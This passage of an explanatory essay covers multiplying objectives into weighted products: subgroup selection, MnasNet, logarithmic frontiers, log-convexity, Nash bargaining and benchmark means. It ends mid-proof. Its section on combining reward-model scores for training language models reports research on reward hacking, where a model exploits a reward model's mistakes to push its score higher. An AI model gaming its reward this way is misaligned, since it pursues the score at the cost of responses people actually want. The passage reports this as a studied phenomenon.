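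### Using exponents to explore a frontier

Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, uses an exponent to find groups of people who respond unusually well to a treatment. A group's description has to be readable, such as "people who meet conditions A and B, or condition C". A broad description covers many people but tends to have a smaller average effect. Chiu's formula is

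size^α × effect

where size is the share of people in the group, and the effect is on a rescaled measure. At α = 0 the size of the group doesn't matter. As α rises, the formula accepts larger losses of effect in return for a larger group. For instance, if one group contains half the population and has an effect of 5, while another contains an eighth and has an effect of 10, they tie at α = 0.5. Any larger α favours the bigger group.

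Chiu varies α to produce a range of groups, then looks at the results. In a simulation with 1,000 people and a bulging frontier, both the product and a weighted sum found every point on the frontier. When Chiu changed the effects so that the frontier sagged, the weighted sum found none of the points between the ends, and the product found only some. Which ones the product can find depends on the frontier's shape on logarithmic axes.

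Chiu also applied the method to Job Corps, a training programme for young Americans, using data on 7,830 people from a randomised study. The outcome was weekly earnings three years after assignment. The smallest groups had at most about double the effect of the larger ones, and they were so small that a new test would have had little chance of detecting it. The groups whose effects were most likely to be detected covered more than 80 per cent of the sample and still had above-average effects. The product generates the candidates on the frontier, and Chiu suggests the chance of detection as one criterion for choosing among them.

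*MnasNet* (2018) chooses an exponent so that no point on the frontier scores much higher than the others. The paper describes an automated search for image-recognition networks that are accurate but run quickly on a phone. It scores each network by accuracy × (time/T)^w, where T is a target running time and w is negative because shorter times are better. The researchers had noticed that doubling the running time usually raised accuracy by about five per cent of its value. They wanted the slower and faster networks to score the same, which requires 1.05 × 2^w = 1, or w ≈ −0.07.

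If that pattern held exactly, all the best networks would tie. The researchers wanted this because they hoped to find several good trade-offs in a single search. Three of their reported networks have accuracies of 75.2, 75.6 and 76.7 per cent and take 78, 84 and 103 milliseconds. With the target of 75 milliseconds, the formula gives them scores of 74.99, 75.00 and 75.02, which is almost a tie. These scores use accuracies after full training, whereas the search used much shorter training runs.

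### When the product is the thing itself

Cournot's main example is a man who owns a mineral spring with unique healing properties and has no production costs. At 100 francs a litre he would sell very little, and at a price of zero he would earn nothing. He wants the price that maximises his revenue, which is the price times the number of litres sold. Multiplying the two needs no further justification, because he cares about price and quantity only for the revenue they bring.

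He can use the percentage rule to decide whether to raise or lower the price. Cournot elsewhere supposes that sugar consumption falls from 100 million kilograms to 99 million when the price rises from 2 francs to 2.10. A five per cent rise in price reduces sales by only one per cent, so revenue rises from 200 million francs to 207.9 million.

The translator's product can also be the quantity the client wants. If the accuracy score is the percentage of pages the client can use, then speed times accuracy, divided by 100, is the number of usable pages per hour. This peaks at 3.85, when the translator works at 5.77 pages per hour. A client who can discard bad pages for free and only wants the most good ones should choose that speed. Chiu's formula resembles the total benefit of a treatment, which is the number of people treated times their average effect. But Chiu subtracts the smallest individual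 effect before multiplying, so even at α = 1 the formula generally measures something else.

Maximising such a product is right only if the product measures everything the chooser wants. When Cournot adds production costs, the seller maximises revenue minus costs instead of revenue alone. Similarly, if the translator's client loses half the value of a good page for every bad page thrown away, the best speed drops to 4.71 pages per hour, with an accuracy of 77.8.

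In other cases the product is only a way to compromise between speed and accuracy. If the accuracy score is a general grade for style and precision, a product of 385 isn't a number of pages or of anything else the client could use. The client may still like the point it picks, but needs a reason to multiply speed by the grade rather than add them or use another formula. *MnasNet* uses a weighted product because it is easy to customise, and says that a weighted sum should also work.

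Hardware engineers balance energy use against speed by minimising the product energy × delay^n, where a larger n puts more emphasis on speed. Programmers have borrowed this product to judge software, but *Metrics for Energy-Aware Software Optimisation* (Roberts, Wright and colleagues, 2017) argues that it is unsuitable for that.

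## What does taking logarithms change?

An engineer who minimises energy × delay^n could minimise ln(energy) + n ln(delay) instead and would end up with the same design. (ln is the natural logarithm.) Logarithms turn products into sums and powers into multiples, so for any positive x and y

ln(x^a × y^b) = a ln x + b ln y

The logarithm of a weighted product is therefore a weighted sum of logarithms, with the exponents as the weights. Some authors write the product only in this form. For instance, *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a paper on training software agents with several rewards, defines the product of the agent's returns as a sum of their logarithms.

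The choice stays the same because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. For the translator who works from scratch, with y = 100 − x²:

| Speed and accuracy | xy | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 75) | 375 | 5.93 |
| (5.77, 66.7) | 385 | 5.95 |
| (8, 36) | 288 | 5.66 |

Any other rising transformation of the whole score, such as its square root, keeps the order too.

### Transforming the total or the parts

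A client who maximises x + y gets (0.5, 99.75). Maximising ln(x + y) gives the same point, because taking the logarithm of the totals doesn't change their order. Maximising ln x + ln y gives (5.77, 66.7), because the logarithm is applied to each objective before they are added.

Taking the logarithm of speed x keeps speeds in the same order but changes the sizes of the gaps between them. Those sizes matter when two objectives are added, because a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Going from 1 page per hour to 2 adds 0.69 to ln x, and so does going from 5 to 10, although the second increase is five times as large in pages per hour.

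The client can also take the logarithm of just one objective. Maximising x + ln y gives 9.05 pages per hour at an accuracy of 18.1, while maximising ln x + y gives 0.71 pages per hour at an accuracy of 99.5. The effect of taking logarithms can therefore range from no change to a move along most of the frontier.

### When a sum is already a product

The conversion also works in reverse. Since exp(ax + by) = exp(ax) × exp(by), every weighted sum ranks options in the same order as a product of exponentials. So the same ranking can be written as a sum or a product, depending on the scale of the numbers.

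Some common scales, such as the decibel, are already logarithmic. An amplifier with a gain of 10 decibels multiplies a signal's power by 10, and one with a gain of 20 decibels multiplies it by 100. Connected in series, they have a gain of 30 decibels, which is a factor of 1,000. An engineer who picks the design with the highest sum of two signal-to-noise ratios in decibels is maximising the product of the ratios.

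Log-probabilities work the same way. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the logarithms are −0.69 and −1.61. They add up to −2.30, which is the logarithm of 0.1, the probability that both occur. Multiplying the two logarithms would be a mistake, because the result, about 1.1, gets larger as the events become less likely.

### The frontier on logarithmic axes

Suppose the client redraws the frontier with ln x on the horizontal axis and ln y on the vertical axis. On this log frontier, a weighted product becomes a weighted sum, so its level curves are straight lines of slope −a/b. The results about weighted sums therefore apply, and products with positive exponents pick exactly the points that are supported on the log frontier.

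The slope of the log frontier is the elasticity of the original one, since a small step in ln x corresponds to a percentage change in x. Equal exponents give lines of slope −1, so maximizing the product selects a point where the elasticity is −1. Changing units doesn't affect the choice. Counting pages per eight-hour day instead of per hour adds ln 8 to every value of ln x, which shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape, so a line of a given slope touches it at the same option.

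The hurried translator's frontier, y = (10 − x)², curves inwards on ordinary axes, so weighted sums pick only its two ends. On log axes its slope is the elasticity, −2x/(10 − x), which falls steadily from 0 towards minus infinity as speed rises, so the frontier bulges outwards. Maximising a product of x and y with equal exponents picks (3.33, 44.4), and other exponents pick every other point between the ends. A client who wants (3, 49), which no weighted sum picks, can maximise x⁶y⁷, because the elasticity there is −6/7.

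The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the two ends of the frontier, where every product is zero, don't appear on the log plot. On this frontier, products pick every point except the two ends, which are the only points that weighted sums pick.

More generally, a product can reach any point that a weighted sum can, if both objectives are positive there. Suppose ax + by is highest at (x\*, y\*).

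1. Let u = x/x\* and v = y/y\*, and let p = ax\*/(ax\* + by\*) and q = 1 − p. Dividing the weighted sum by its highest value gives pu + qv, so this is never above 1.
2. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so u^p × v^q is never above 1 either.
3. At (x\*, y\*) it equals 1, so the product with exponents p and q is highest there.

For example, the weighted sum 10x + y picks (5, 75). The product x^a y^b picks the same point when a/b = 50/75 = 2/3, and the elasticity of the frontier there is −2/3.

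Logarithms help because they change which point lies midway between two others. The midpoint of (2, 64) and (8, 4) on ordinary axes is (5, 34), which the hurried translator can't manage. On logarithmic axes the midpoint is the pair of geometric means, (4, 16), which is well within reach because the translator can score 36 at 4 pages per hour.

### Points that no product can pick

A log frontier can have dents too. Suppose a client has three options, (1, 16), (2, 5) and (16, 1), and none dominates another. For a weighted product to pick (2, 5):

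- To match (1, 16), it needs 2^a × 5^b ≥ 16^b, so a/b must be at least ln 3.2 / ln 2, or 1.68.
- To match (16, 1), it needs 2^a × 5^b ≥ 16^a, so a/b must be at most ln 5 / ln 8, or 0.77.

No exponents meet both conditions. With equal exponents the products are 16, 10 and 16.

The translator with the machine translation tool has the same problem over a wide range of speeds. The tool doubles speed and halves accuracy, which on logarithmic axes shifts the original curve right by ln 2 and down by ln 2. The combined frontier therefore has a dent where the two curves cross. A line of slope −1 touches this frontier at 5.77 and 11.55 pages per hour, the two speeds that tie for the highest product, and lies above the frontier between them. No choice of exponents therefore makes a speed between those two optimal.

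If the frontier is xy = 100, with speeds from 1 to 100, taking logarithms turns it into a straight line. All its points tie when the exponents are equal, and any other exponents pick one of the ends. Such ties are rare, because Klemenc and Scagliotti's theorem on weighted sums also applies to sums of logarithms, but here the tie occurs at equal exponents, which most people would try first.

### Log-convexity

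Qin and colleagues work out when products behave well in general. Two parties bargain, and the objectives are each side's gain over what it gets without a deal. They assume that the feasible set is closed and bounded above, that some deal leaves both sides better off, and that either side can always accept less. They call a problem log-convex if the straight line between any two points of the log frontier lies in the interior of the redrawn set, except at its two endpoints.

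Their first theorem is that the weighted product has exactly one maximum for every choice of positive exponents if and only if the problem is log-convex. If the problem is log-convex and two deals tied for the highest product, the midpoint between them on the log picture would have the same score and lie inside the set, so a slightly better deal would exist, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if the log frontier has a dent or a straight stretch, some line touches it in more than one place, and the exponents that match the line's slope produce a tie. The full proof takes more work, partly because the log picture stretches to minus infinity.

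Checking log-convexity directly can be awkward, so Qin and colleagues give a test for smooth frontiers that slope downwards. If the elasticity falls strictly from one end to the other, the problem is log-convex. The frontiers for the careful and the hurried translator both pass. On xy = 100 the elasticity is −1 everywhere, so it doesn't fall. With the machine translation tool, the elasticity drops to −2.67 at the crossing and then jumps up to −0.33.

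Every convex problem with these properties stays convex after taking logarithms, because geometric means are never larger than arithmetic ones. Taking logarithms also makes some non-convex problems convex. Economists usually handle non-convex problems by letting the parties hold lotteries over deals, but Qin and colleagues argue that this isn't always realistic, since whoever loses the lottery may no longer want to honour its result.

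### Two firms and a wage

Their main example has two firms that sell the same product. At a price of p the market buys 20 − p units. Firm 1 has no production costs and firm 2 pays 10 per unit. The firms agree on how much each will produce, but neither pays the other, since such payments could attract the attention of antitrust authorities. If π₁ and π₂ are the profits, the frontier is

π₁ = 100 − π₂ − 3(5π₂)^(2/3)

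for π₂ between 0 and 25. Firm 1 earns 100 if it has the market to itself, and firm 2 earns 25. The curve between these ends sags, so a weighted sum of profits always hands the whole market to one firm. The two ends tie when firm 2's profit counts four times as much as firm 1's.

Maximising the product of the profits gives a deal in between. If the firms sell q₁ and q₂ units, their profits are pq₁ and (p − 10)q₂, and the product is p(p − 10) × q₁q₂. At any given price, total output is fixed at 20 − p, so the product is highest when the firms sell equal amounts. The best price therefore maximises p(p − 10)(20 − p)², which gives a price of about 13.90. Each firm sells about 3.05 units, and the profits are about (42.4, 11.9).

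The elasticity falls strictly along this frontier, so every pair of positive exponents has a single best deal. Qin and colleagues prove the same for a wide class of demand curves. But the deal looks poor next to a coin toss for the whole market, which would give the firms 50 and 12.5 on average. Log-convexity guarantees that the product has one answer without lotteries, but lotteries can still be worthwhile.

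Their other application is to a company that bargains with its workers over a wage and then sets its own price. Suppose the company sells 40 − 4p units at a price of p, and its only cost is a wage of w per unit. Its best price is (10 + w)/2, which gives a profit of (10 − w)². This is the same curve as the hurried translator's, with the wage in place of speed and profit in place of accuracy. If neither side gets anything without a deal, and the workers care only about the wage per unit, maximizing the product of the wage and the profit gives a wage of 3.33 and a profit of 44.4.

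### A test on two known frontiers

Frommann tests formulas on the non-convex cost frontier c₂ = 1 − 0.5c₁ − 0.5c₁² and on one with a convex feasible set, which also runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0):

c₂ = (4/3) × (1/(1 + c₁)² − 1/4)

Frommann marked 10,001 points on each curve and recorded which one each formula chose at 99 settings of its parameter, from 0.01 to 0.99.

On the non-convex problem, the weighted sum picked an end of the frontier at every setting. It often picked an end on the convex problem too. That frontier's slope runs from −8/3 to −1/3, and only the weights from 0.26 to 0.72 match a slope in that range, so the other 52 settings lead to an end.

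The multiplicative formula Frommann used turns each cost c into a score of 1 − c², called its desirability, and then takes a weighted geometric mean of the two scores. Multiplying the costs themselves wouldn't be useful, because their product is lowest when either is zero. On the non-convex problem, the points the formula picked lay between the ends and clustered around the balanced one, where both costs are about 0.56. On the convex problem, its points clustered around the balanced point more clearly than the weighted sum's points clustered around any point between the ends.

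Frommann notes that the formula avoids the ends partly by construction. At each end one of the costs is 1, so its desirability is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero. Even the most lopsided settings, 0.01 and 0.99, stop short of the ends, at c₁ values of about 0.95 and 0.07.

The experiment also changes two things at once, replacing costs with desirabilities and a sum with a product. On the non-convex frontier, adding the two desirabilities gives 1.37 at the balanced point and 1 at either end. A sum can therefore also select a point between the ends when it uses desirabilities. The results show that a multiplicative formula can reach points that a weighted sum of the raw costs misses, but not how much of this is due to multiplying.

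### Adding log-scores to train language models

Developers often train a language model to produce responses that score well with a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. If they use one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, they need a way to combine the two scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares adding the raw scores with adding logarithms.

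They first pick a reference response for each prompt. If r is the raw score of a new response and r₀ that of the reference, the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the new one is

σ(r − r₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))

Each transformed score is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on that measure. Adding the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness gives the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities. If the two judgements are independent, this product is the probability that the response beats the reference on both.

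In one example, one response has a probability of 0.9 on each measure, and another has 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response ranks well above the other, although the sums of their raw scores tie.

The two responses tie because the raw scores are logarithms of odds, apart from a constant for each prompt, so adding them multiplies the odds. The balanced response has odds of 9 to 1 on both measures, and 9 × 9 = 81. The other has odds of about 0.82 and 99, which also multiply to 81. Both methods therefore use products, one of odds and the other of probabilities. Odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, so very high odds on one measure can make up for a poor result on the other. A high probability can't compensate as much because it can't go above 1.

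Wang and colleagues used about 44,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, half to train the reward models and half to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For the raw scores they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. They tested each method in two ways:

- In best-of-k sampling, the unchanged model writes up to 191 responses and the formula picks one.
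- In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model to raise its average score, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

A response counted as a success if a larger, separate scoring model rated it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-scores did better in both tests, and at every level of drift in reinforcement learning. With log-scores, the two scores of a typical response were also closer together.

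This measure of success suits the log-scores, since it only counts responses that do well on both objectives. Apart from its effect on how objectives combine, the transformation flattens out at high scores, so the model gains little by exploiting a reward model's mistakes to push a good score higher. Wang and colleagues think this explains much of the advantage at high drift. At low drift and in best-of-k sampling, where there was little of this exploitation, they attribute the advantage to the way the scores combine.

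Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, isolated the second effect by training with a single reward. A judge compared the trained models with the starting model, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement. After correcting for length, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1 per cent of the comparisons, the one trained on log-scores won 47.6 per cent, and the one trained on the plain probability, without the logarithm, won 70.8 per cent. For a single prompt, the probability and its logarithm rank all responses in the same order, but they lead to different models because training maximises an average, and the average of logarithms isn't the logarithm of the average.

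*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the harmlessness score r with ln(r + 1) when it is positive and 2r when it is negative, then adds the unchanged helpfulness score. When ties were excluded, an automated judge preferred the model trained on this reward to one trained on the plain sum in 75 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness and 52 per cent for helpfulness. Removing the logarithm but keeping the doubled penalty made little difference, so most of the benefit seems to have come from punishing bad scores more heavily.

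*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares a sum with a product more directly, in drug design. It trains a language model to modify molecules so that some properties improve and others stay as they are. A molecule counts as a success if every property meets its target.

| Training score | Successes | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7% | 0.58 |
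| Arithmetic mean of the properties | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean, properties rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 48.9% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean left the model worse than before, apparently because it improved the easy properties and sacrificed the rest. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a "concave" frontier, but a sum is driven to the ends of a frontier only when the frontier sags inward. Differences in units may also have contributed, since the two means were compared before the rescaling step and a property with a wide range of values can dominate a sum. The measure of success favours balance between the properties, as it does in the work by Wang and colleagues.

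The problem is worse when the test uses the training formula. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, trained a chat model on √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L the model's, each a weighted sum of measures such as answer quality and length. They report a 7.2 per cent gain in "social welfare", which they define as the same geometric mean. They also found that people were 11.3 per cent more satisfied, which is better evidence that the whole method works. But the method also changes how the model reasons, so the improvement may not come from the formula alone.

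*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that selects items for an online shopping feed. The system trains on a weighted geometric mean of separate scores for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. Compared with three other training methods, this one had the largest estimated gains in orders and sales value, but one of the alternatives gained about 15 per cent in clicks, against 8 per cent for the geometric mean.

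Together, these experiments support using scores that weigh low values heavily when a response or molecule has to be acceptable on every criterion. They are weaker evidence for the logarithm in particular, which made little difference in one ablation and performed worse than a bounded score in another test.

### Zeros, negatives and very small numbers

The product xy is defined when an objective is zero, but ln x + ln y isn't. Treating ln 0 as minus infinity keeps the ranking the same and puts every pair containing a zero last, but a program may stop with an error when it tries to compute ln 0.

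A common fix is to set a minimum score. *OneTrans-GSR* needs one because it rescales each score so that the worst of the 32 candidate lists gets 0 and the best gets 1. Without a minimum, a list that was the worst on clicks would get a total of zero even if it was the best on everything else. The system therefore raises any score below 0.0001 to that value. With four exponents of ¼, a list that is worst on one measure and best on the other three would get a total of 0.0001^¼, or 0.1. A minimum of 0.01 would give it 0.32, so the choice of minimum affects how much a single low score reduces the total.

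Another fix is to add 1 to each objective before taking logarithms. This also has a drawback, because it changes the translator's best speed from 5.77 to 5.48 pages per hour.

Negative values are a more serious problem. The product of −2 and −3 is 6, so a program that multiplies scores could rank a loss on both objectives above a gain of 2 on each. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so taking logarithms at least reveals the mistake. In one version of their method, where scores can be negative, Gao and colleagues combine them with a smooth version of the minimum instead of a geometric mean.

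With many factors, logarithms are often the only practical way to compute a product. Multiplying 400 probabilities of 0.1 gives 10^−400, which is smaller than the smallest positive number that computers normally store, about 5 × 10^−324. The program rounds it to zero. A better option with a product of 10^−390 also becomes zero, so the two tie. The sums of their natural logarithms, about −921 and −898, are easy to store and compare.

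Logarithms also make the best point easier to find. Many optimisation programs rely on the score being concave, which means that its growth never speeds up along any straight line. The product is not concave, since it rises from 1 to 4 to 9 at the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The sum of logarithms rises from 0 to 1.39 to 2.20 at the same points and is concave everywhere, so on a convex set any local maximum a program finds is also the overall maximum.

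## Why multiply the objectives rather than combine them in another way?

The point that maximizes the product is easy to compute, but choosing it needs some other justification. One argument is about units, another is about what two bargainers would accept as fair, and a third is about reconciling the highest total with the best result for whoever gains least.

### Rankings that don't depend on units

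Counting pages per day instead of per hour leaves the product's choice alone but changes the choice of a sum with fixed weights. It turns out that weighted products are the only reasonable rankings that no change of units can affect. The exact conditions, for options where both objectives are positive, are:

- Multiplying every speed by one positive number, or every accuracy score by another, never changes how two options rank.
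- Raising either objective makes an option better.
- The ranking is continuous, so if one option beats another, it still does after a small enough change to either.

Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, prove that every such ranking is the ranking by some weighted product. Their result covers the utilities of any number of people, and "ratio-scale" means that utility, like length, has a fixed zero but no fixed unit. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives a matching result for a consumer's preferences over bundles of goods and cites a 1989 paper by Trockel.

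Ranking points by the product of speed and accuracy gives the same order if every speed, or every accuracy score, is multiplied by the same positive number. On logarithmic axes, rescaling speed shifts every point sideways by the same distance, and rescaling accuracy shifts every point up or down by the same distance. Either shift adds the same amount to the logarithm of every product, so the ranking doesn't change.

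1. Take any point P. A step to the right of P is better than P and a step down is worse. By continuity, some point on the straight line between those two points ties with P. Call it Q. It lies below P and to the right.
2. The midpoint M of P and Q ties with them. Suppose M ranked above P. Shifting both points by half the distance from P to Q would then put Q above M, and therefore above P, but P and Q tie. For the same reason M can't rank below P.
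3. Halving again and again gives ties at a quarter of the way, an eighth, and so on, and continuity fills the gaps. Shifting the segment along its own direction extends the tie to the whole line through P and Q.
4. Shifting that line to any other point gives the level curve there. The level curves are therefore parallel straight lines that slope downwards.

These are the level curves of a ln x + b ln y, with a and b positive, so the options are ranked by x^a × y^b. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010), which also uses midpoints, proves a version of the same step for any number of objectives. A ranking orders options by a weighted sum if it is continuous, adding the same vector to every option leaves it unchanged, and raising every objective always improves an option.

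The theorem doesn't determine the exponents, but a single comparison fixes their ratio. Suppose the client thinks (4, 72) and (8, 36) are equally good, so that doubling the speed makes up for halving the accuracy. The same trade-off must then hold at every point, so (3, 80) must tie with (6, 40), for example. The exponents are therefore equal, and the client is maximising xy.

### When a fixed exchange rate is reasonable

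A client who values a page at ten accuracy points can reasonably reject the first condition. If the units change, this client adjusts the weights and gets the same answer. So arbitrary units don't by themselves rule out weighted sums.

The condition rules out any fixed exchange rate. With 10x + y, the client prefers (5, 75) to (8, 36), by 125 to 116. If dictation software doubled both speeds, the client would prefer (16, 36) to (10, 75), by 196 to 175. The condition forbids this reversal because doubling the speeds changes the numbers in the same way as counting pages per two hours. But with the software the client actually gets twice as many pages, so they have a good reason to care more about the difference of six pages than about the earlier difference of three.

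Nebel (2023) mentions this weakness in a footnote to *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, citing several papers that question whether the way a quantity is measured determines which changes a ranking should ignore. The argument is more persuasive for a client who has no exchange rate between the objectives and wants a rule that doesn't need one.

### A dispute about computer benchmarks

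In the 1980s, computer engineers disagreed about whether to use the geometric mean to summarise test results. Suppose computer A runs one program in 1 second and another in 1,000 seconds, while computer B takes 10 and 100 seconds. A common way to report such results is to divide each time by that program's time on a reference computer, then average the ratios.

| Reference computer | Arithmetic mean for A | Arithmetic mean for B | Geometric mean for A | Geometric mean for B |
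|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.05 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean makes whichever computer is the reference look about five times as fast as the other, but under the geometric mean they tie, whatever the reference. Changing the reference divides each program's times by a constant, which is a change of units, so it can't affect a ranking by products. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for results of this kind in 1986.

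The figures for A and B come from a reply to that paper. Smith (1988) accepts in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that the geometric mean gives a consistent answer, but calls it "consistently wrong". A needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs, and B needs 110. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* makes the same comparison and adds that the two computers would take equally long only if the user ran the first program 100 times as often as the second.

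Smith also reuses an example from Fleming and Wallace. Three processors run two programs, which make up 60 and 40 per cent of the work.

| Processor | First program | Second program | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the most time for the whole workload but has the best geometric mean. Smith's solution is to add up the times before dividing by the reference computer's total. The ratio of computer A's total time to computer B's is 9.1 whichever of them is the reference.

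Smith is right about the computers. Both programs' running times are measured in seconds, and anyone waiting for both programs cares about the total, so there is no reason to change the unit for only one of them.

If the two units can only change together, as when a user converts all the times to minutes, many more formulas pass the test. *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin's textbook chapter on comparing outcomes by people's utilities, identifies which formulas pass among those that add up some continuous increasing function of each person's utility. They include the sum itself, the sum of square roots, the sum of logarithms and infinitely many others. The argument from units therefore singles out the product only if the two units can change independently, as with pages and accuracy points.

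### Nash's axioms

Nash got to the product without assuming that anyone ranks the options by a formula. He considered rules that take any bargaining problem between two people and pick one outcome. The feasible set contains the gains in utility that each person could get from a deal, with no deal at zero. It is closed, bounded and convex, and at least one deal benefits both people. *Bargaining*, a set of lecture notes, lists four conditions that such a rule might meet:

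- Efficiency: no feasible outcome dominates the chosen one.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people's gains leaves the feasible set unchanged, both people gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's utility numbers by a positive constant doesn't change which deal the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks a deal from a large set, and some of the other deals then become unavailable, it still picks the same deal.

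Nash didn't list scale invariance as a separate assumption, because the theory of utility he used already treats the unit as arbitrary. He interpreted symmetry as equal skill at bargaining. To defend independence of irrelevant alternatives, he argued that if two rational people would accept a deal as fair when every option is open, they should also be willing to agree in advance to rule out some of the other deals.

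Nash proved that maximising the product of the gains is the only rule that meets all the conditions. To see how the proof works, suppose two people's gains are x and y = 100 − x². Their product is highest at (5.77, 66.7).

1. Divide the first person's gains by 5.77 and the second's by 66.7, and call the results u and v. The product's point is now (1, 1), and the frontier is v = 1.5 − 0.5u².
2. No feasible pair has a total above 2. On this frontier the total u + v is 2 − 0.5(u − 1)², which is highest when u is 1. The earlier argument about the weights hidden in a product gives the same limit for any convex set.
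3. Now enlarge the set to include every pair of gains, each zero or more, with a total of at most 2. This is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and it contains the whole original set. The triangle is symmetric, so the rule must give both people the same gain, and efficiency means that the gains must add up to 2. The rule therefore picks (1, 1).
4. Take away the pairs that were never really available. Since (1, 1) is still there, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the rule still picks it.
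5. Return to the original units. By scale invariance, the rule picks (5.77, 66.7).

In the original units, the long side of the triangle is tangent to the frontier at the chosen point. Nash used a square instead of a triangle to also cover deals in which one person loses.

Dropping any one of the conditions allows other rules. Always walking away without a deal meets every condition except efficiency. Maximising the total gain, with ties broken in favour of the most equal split, meets every condition except scale invariance. Critics have attacked the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, more than the others, and a well-known rival to the product rule drops it.

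### Without symmetry

One rule gives Bill as much as possible and then, if several deals tie, gives Jack as much as possible. It meets all of Nash's conditions except symmetry. If such one-sided rules are excluded, dropping symmetry leaves exactly the rules that maximise a weighted product with positive exponents. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, characterised the rules that meet Nash's other conditions, although Anbarci and Sun credit Harsanyi and Selten with an earlier characterisation in 1972.

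Kalai also showed that unequal exponents can come from symmetric bargaining among more people. Suppose Bill, his twin and Jack bargain as equals, and the twin always gets the same gain as Bill. If Bill's gain is u and Jack's is v, the product of the three gains is u²v. A bargainer with an exponent of 2 is like two identical bargainers with an exponent of 1 each. This gives one way to choose the exponents when the two sides are groups, such as a union with 200 members and another with 100.

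Symmetry is harder to justify when a single client wants both speed and accuracy, because it isn't clear what it would mean for two objectives, unlike two people, to be equally skilled at bargaining. Nash's other conditions can still support a weighted product, but the client has to find the exponents another way, for example by judging when two options are equally good.

### The ball in Nash's barter

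In the barter between Bill and Jack, the deal with the highest product doesn't have the highest total. The total would be higher if Bill kept the ball and nothing else changed.

| Deal | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill gives the ball to Jack | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |

The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so giving it to Jack lowers the sum of their gains. The product rises, however, because Jack's gain grows by 25 per cent while Bill's falls by only 14 per cent.

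Helmedag (2018), in *Barter, efficiency, and money prices*, thinks this makes Nash's deal inefficient. He finds seven trades with a total of 18 and calls Nash's deal "Pareto-inferior" to them. But it isn't Pareto-inferior in the usual sense, because Jack gains 5 from Nash's deal and at most 4 from any of the seven.

A higher total is a good reason to prefer a deal only if Bill's units of utility are worth the same as Jack's, and Nash says that the utility functions in the example are arbitrary. If all of Jack's numbers are tripled, they still describe the same preferences, but the totals become 27 for Nash's deal and 26 for the other, so Nash's deal now has the higher total. The products become 180 and 168, so Nash's deal still has the higher product.

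Helmedag argues that the two people's numbers must have a common unit because Nash adds them as well as multiplying them. But Nash adds them only after rescaling them, as in step 2 of the proof, which works whatever the original units were.

The objection is stronger if the numbers are amounts of money, which Nash thought would often be a good approximation. But if Bill and Jack can also pay each other, handing over the ball no longer maximises the product. Bill can give Jack the book in exchange for the pen, the toy and the knife, so that Bill gains 18 and Jack gains nothing. If Bill then pays Jack 9, both gain 9. The total is 18, the highest possible, and the product is 81, compared with 60 from barter alone.

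Nash makes the same point about money in general. When both people value money at a constant rate and can pay each other freely, maximizing the product gives a deal with the highest total gain, split equally.

### The highest total and the highest minimum

Without money, people who want to maximize the total often disagree with people who want to maximize the lowest gain. Both also need a common scale to compare one person's gains with another's. Suppose again that two people gain x and y = 100 − x². The second person's score is y/100, and the first person's is proportional to x.

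| First person's score when x = 10 | x with the highest total score | x with the highest minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.81 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.18 |
| 1.155 | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.14 |

When the first person's scores are scaled up, maximising the total gives that person more x, because each unit of x now adds more to the total. Maximising the lowest score gives them less x, because they now need less to reach the same score. As the scale changes, the two answers move in opposite directions and cross once, at x = 5.77, which is also the value that maximises the product.

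The example's result holds for any two people whose possible gains form a convex set. Among the pairs of gains where both people gain, only the pair with the highest product can have both the highest total and the highest minimum under the same rescaling.

We can show that the point with the highest product has this property by rescaling the objectives, as Nash did, so that the point becomes (1, 1). No feasible pair then has a total above 2, so (1, 1) has the highest total. A pair with both values above 1 would have a total above 2, so (1, 1) also has the highest minimum.

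Conversely, suppose that u and v are positive and that, after some rescaling, (u, v) has both the highest total and the highest minimum.

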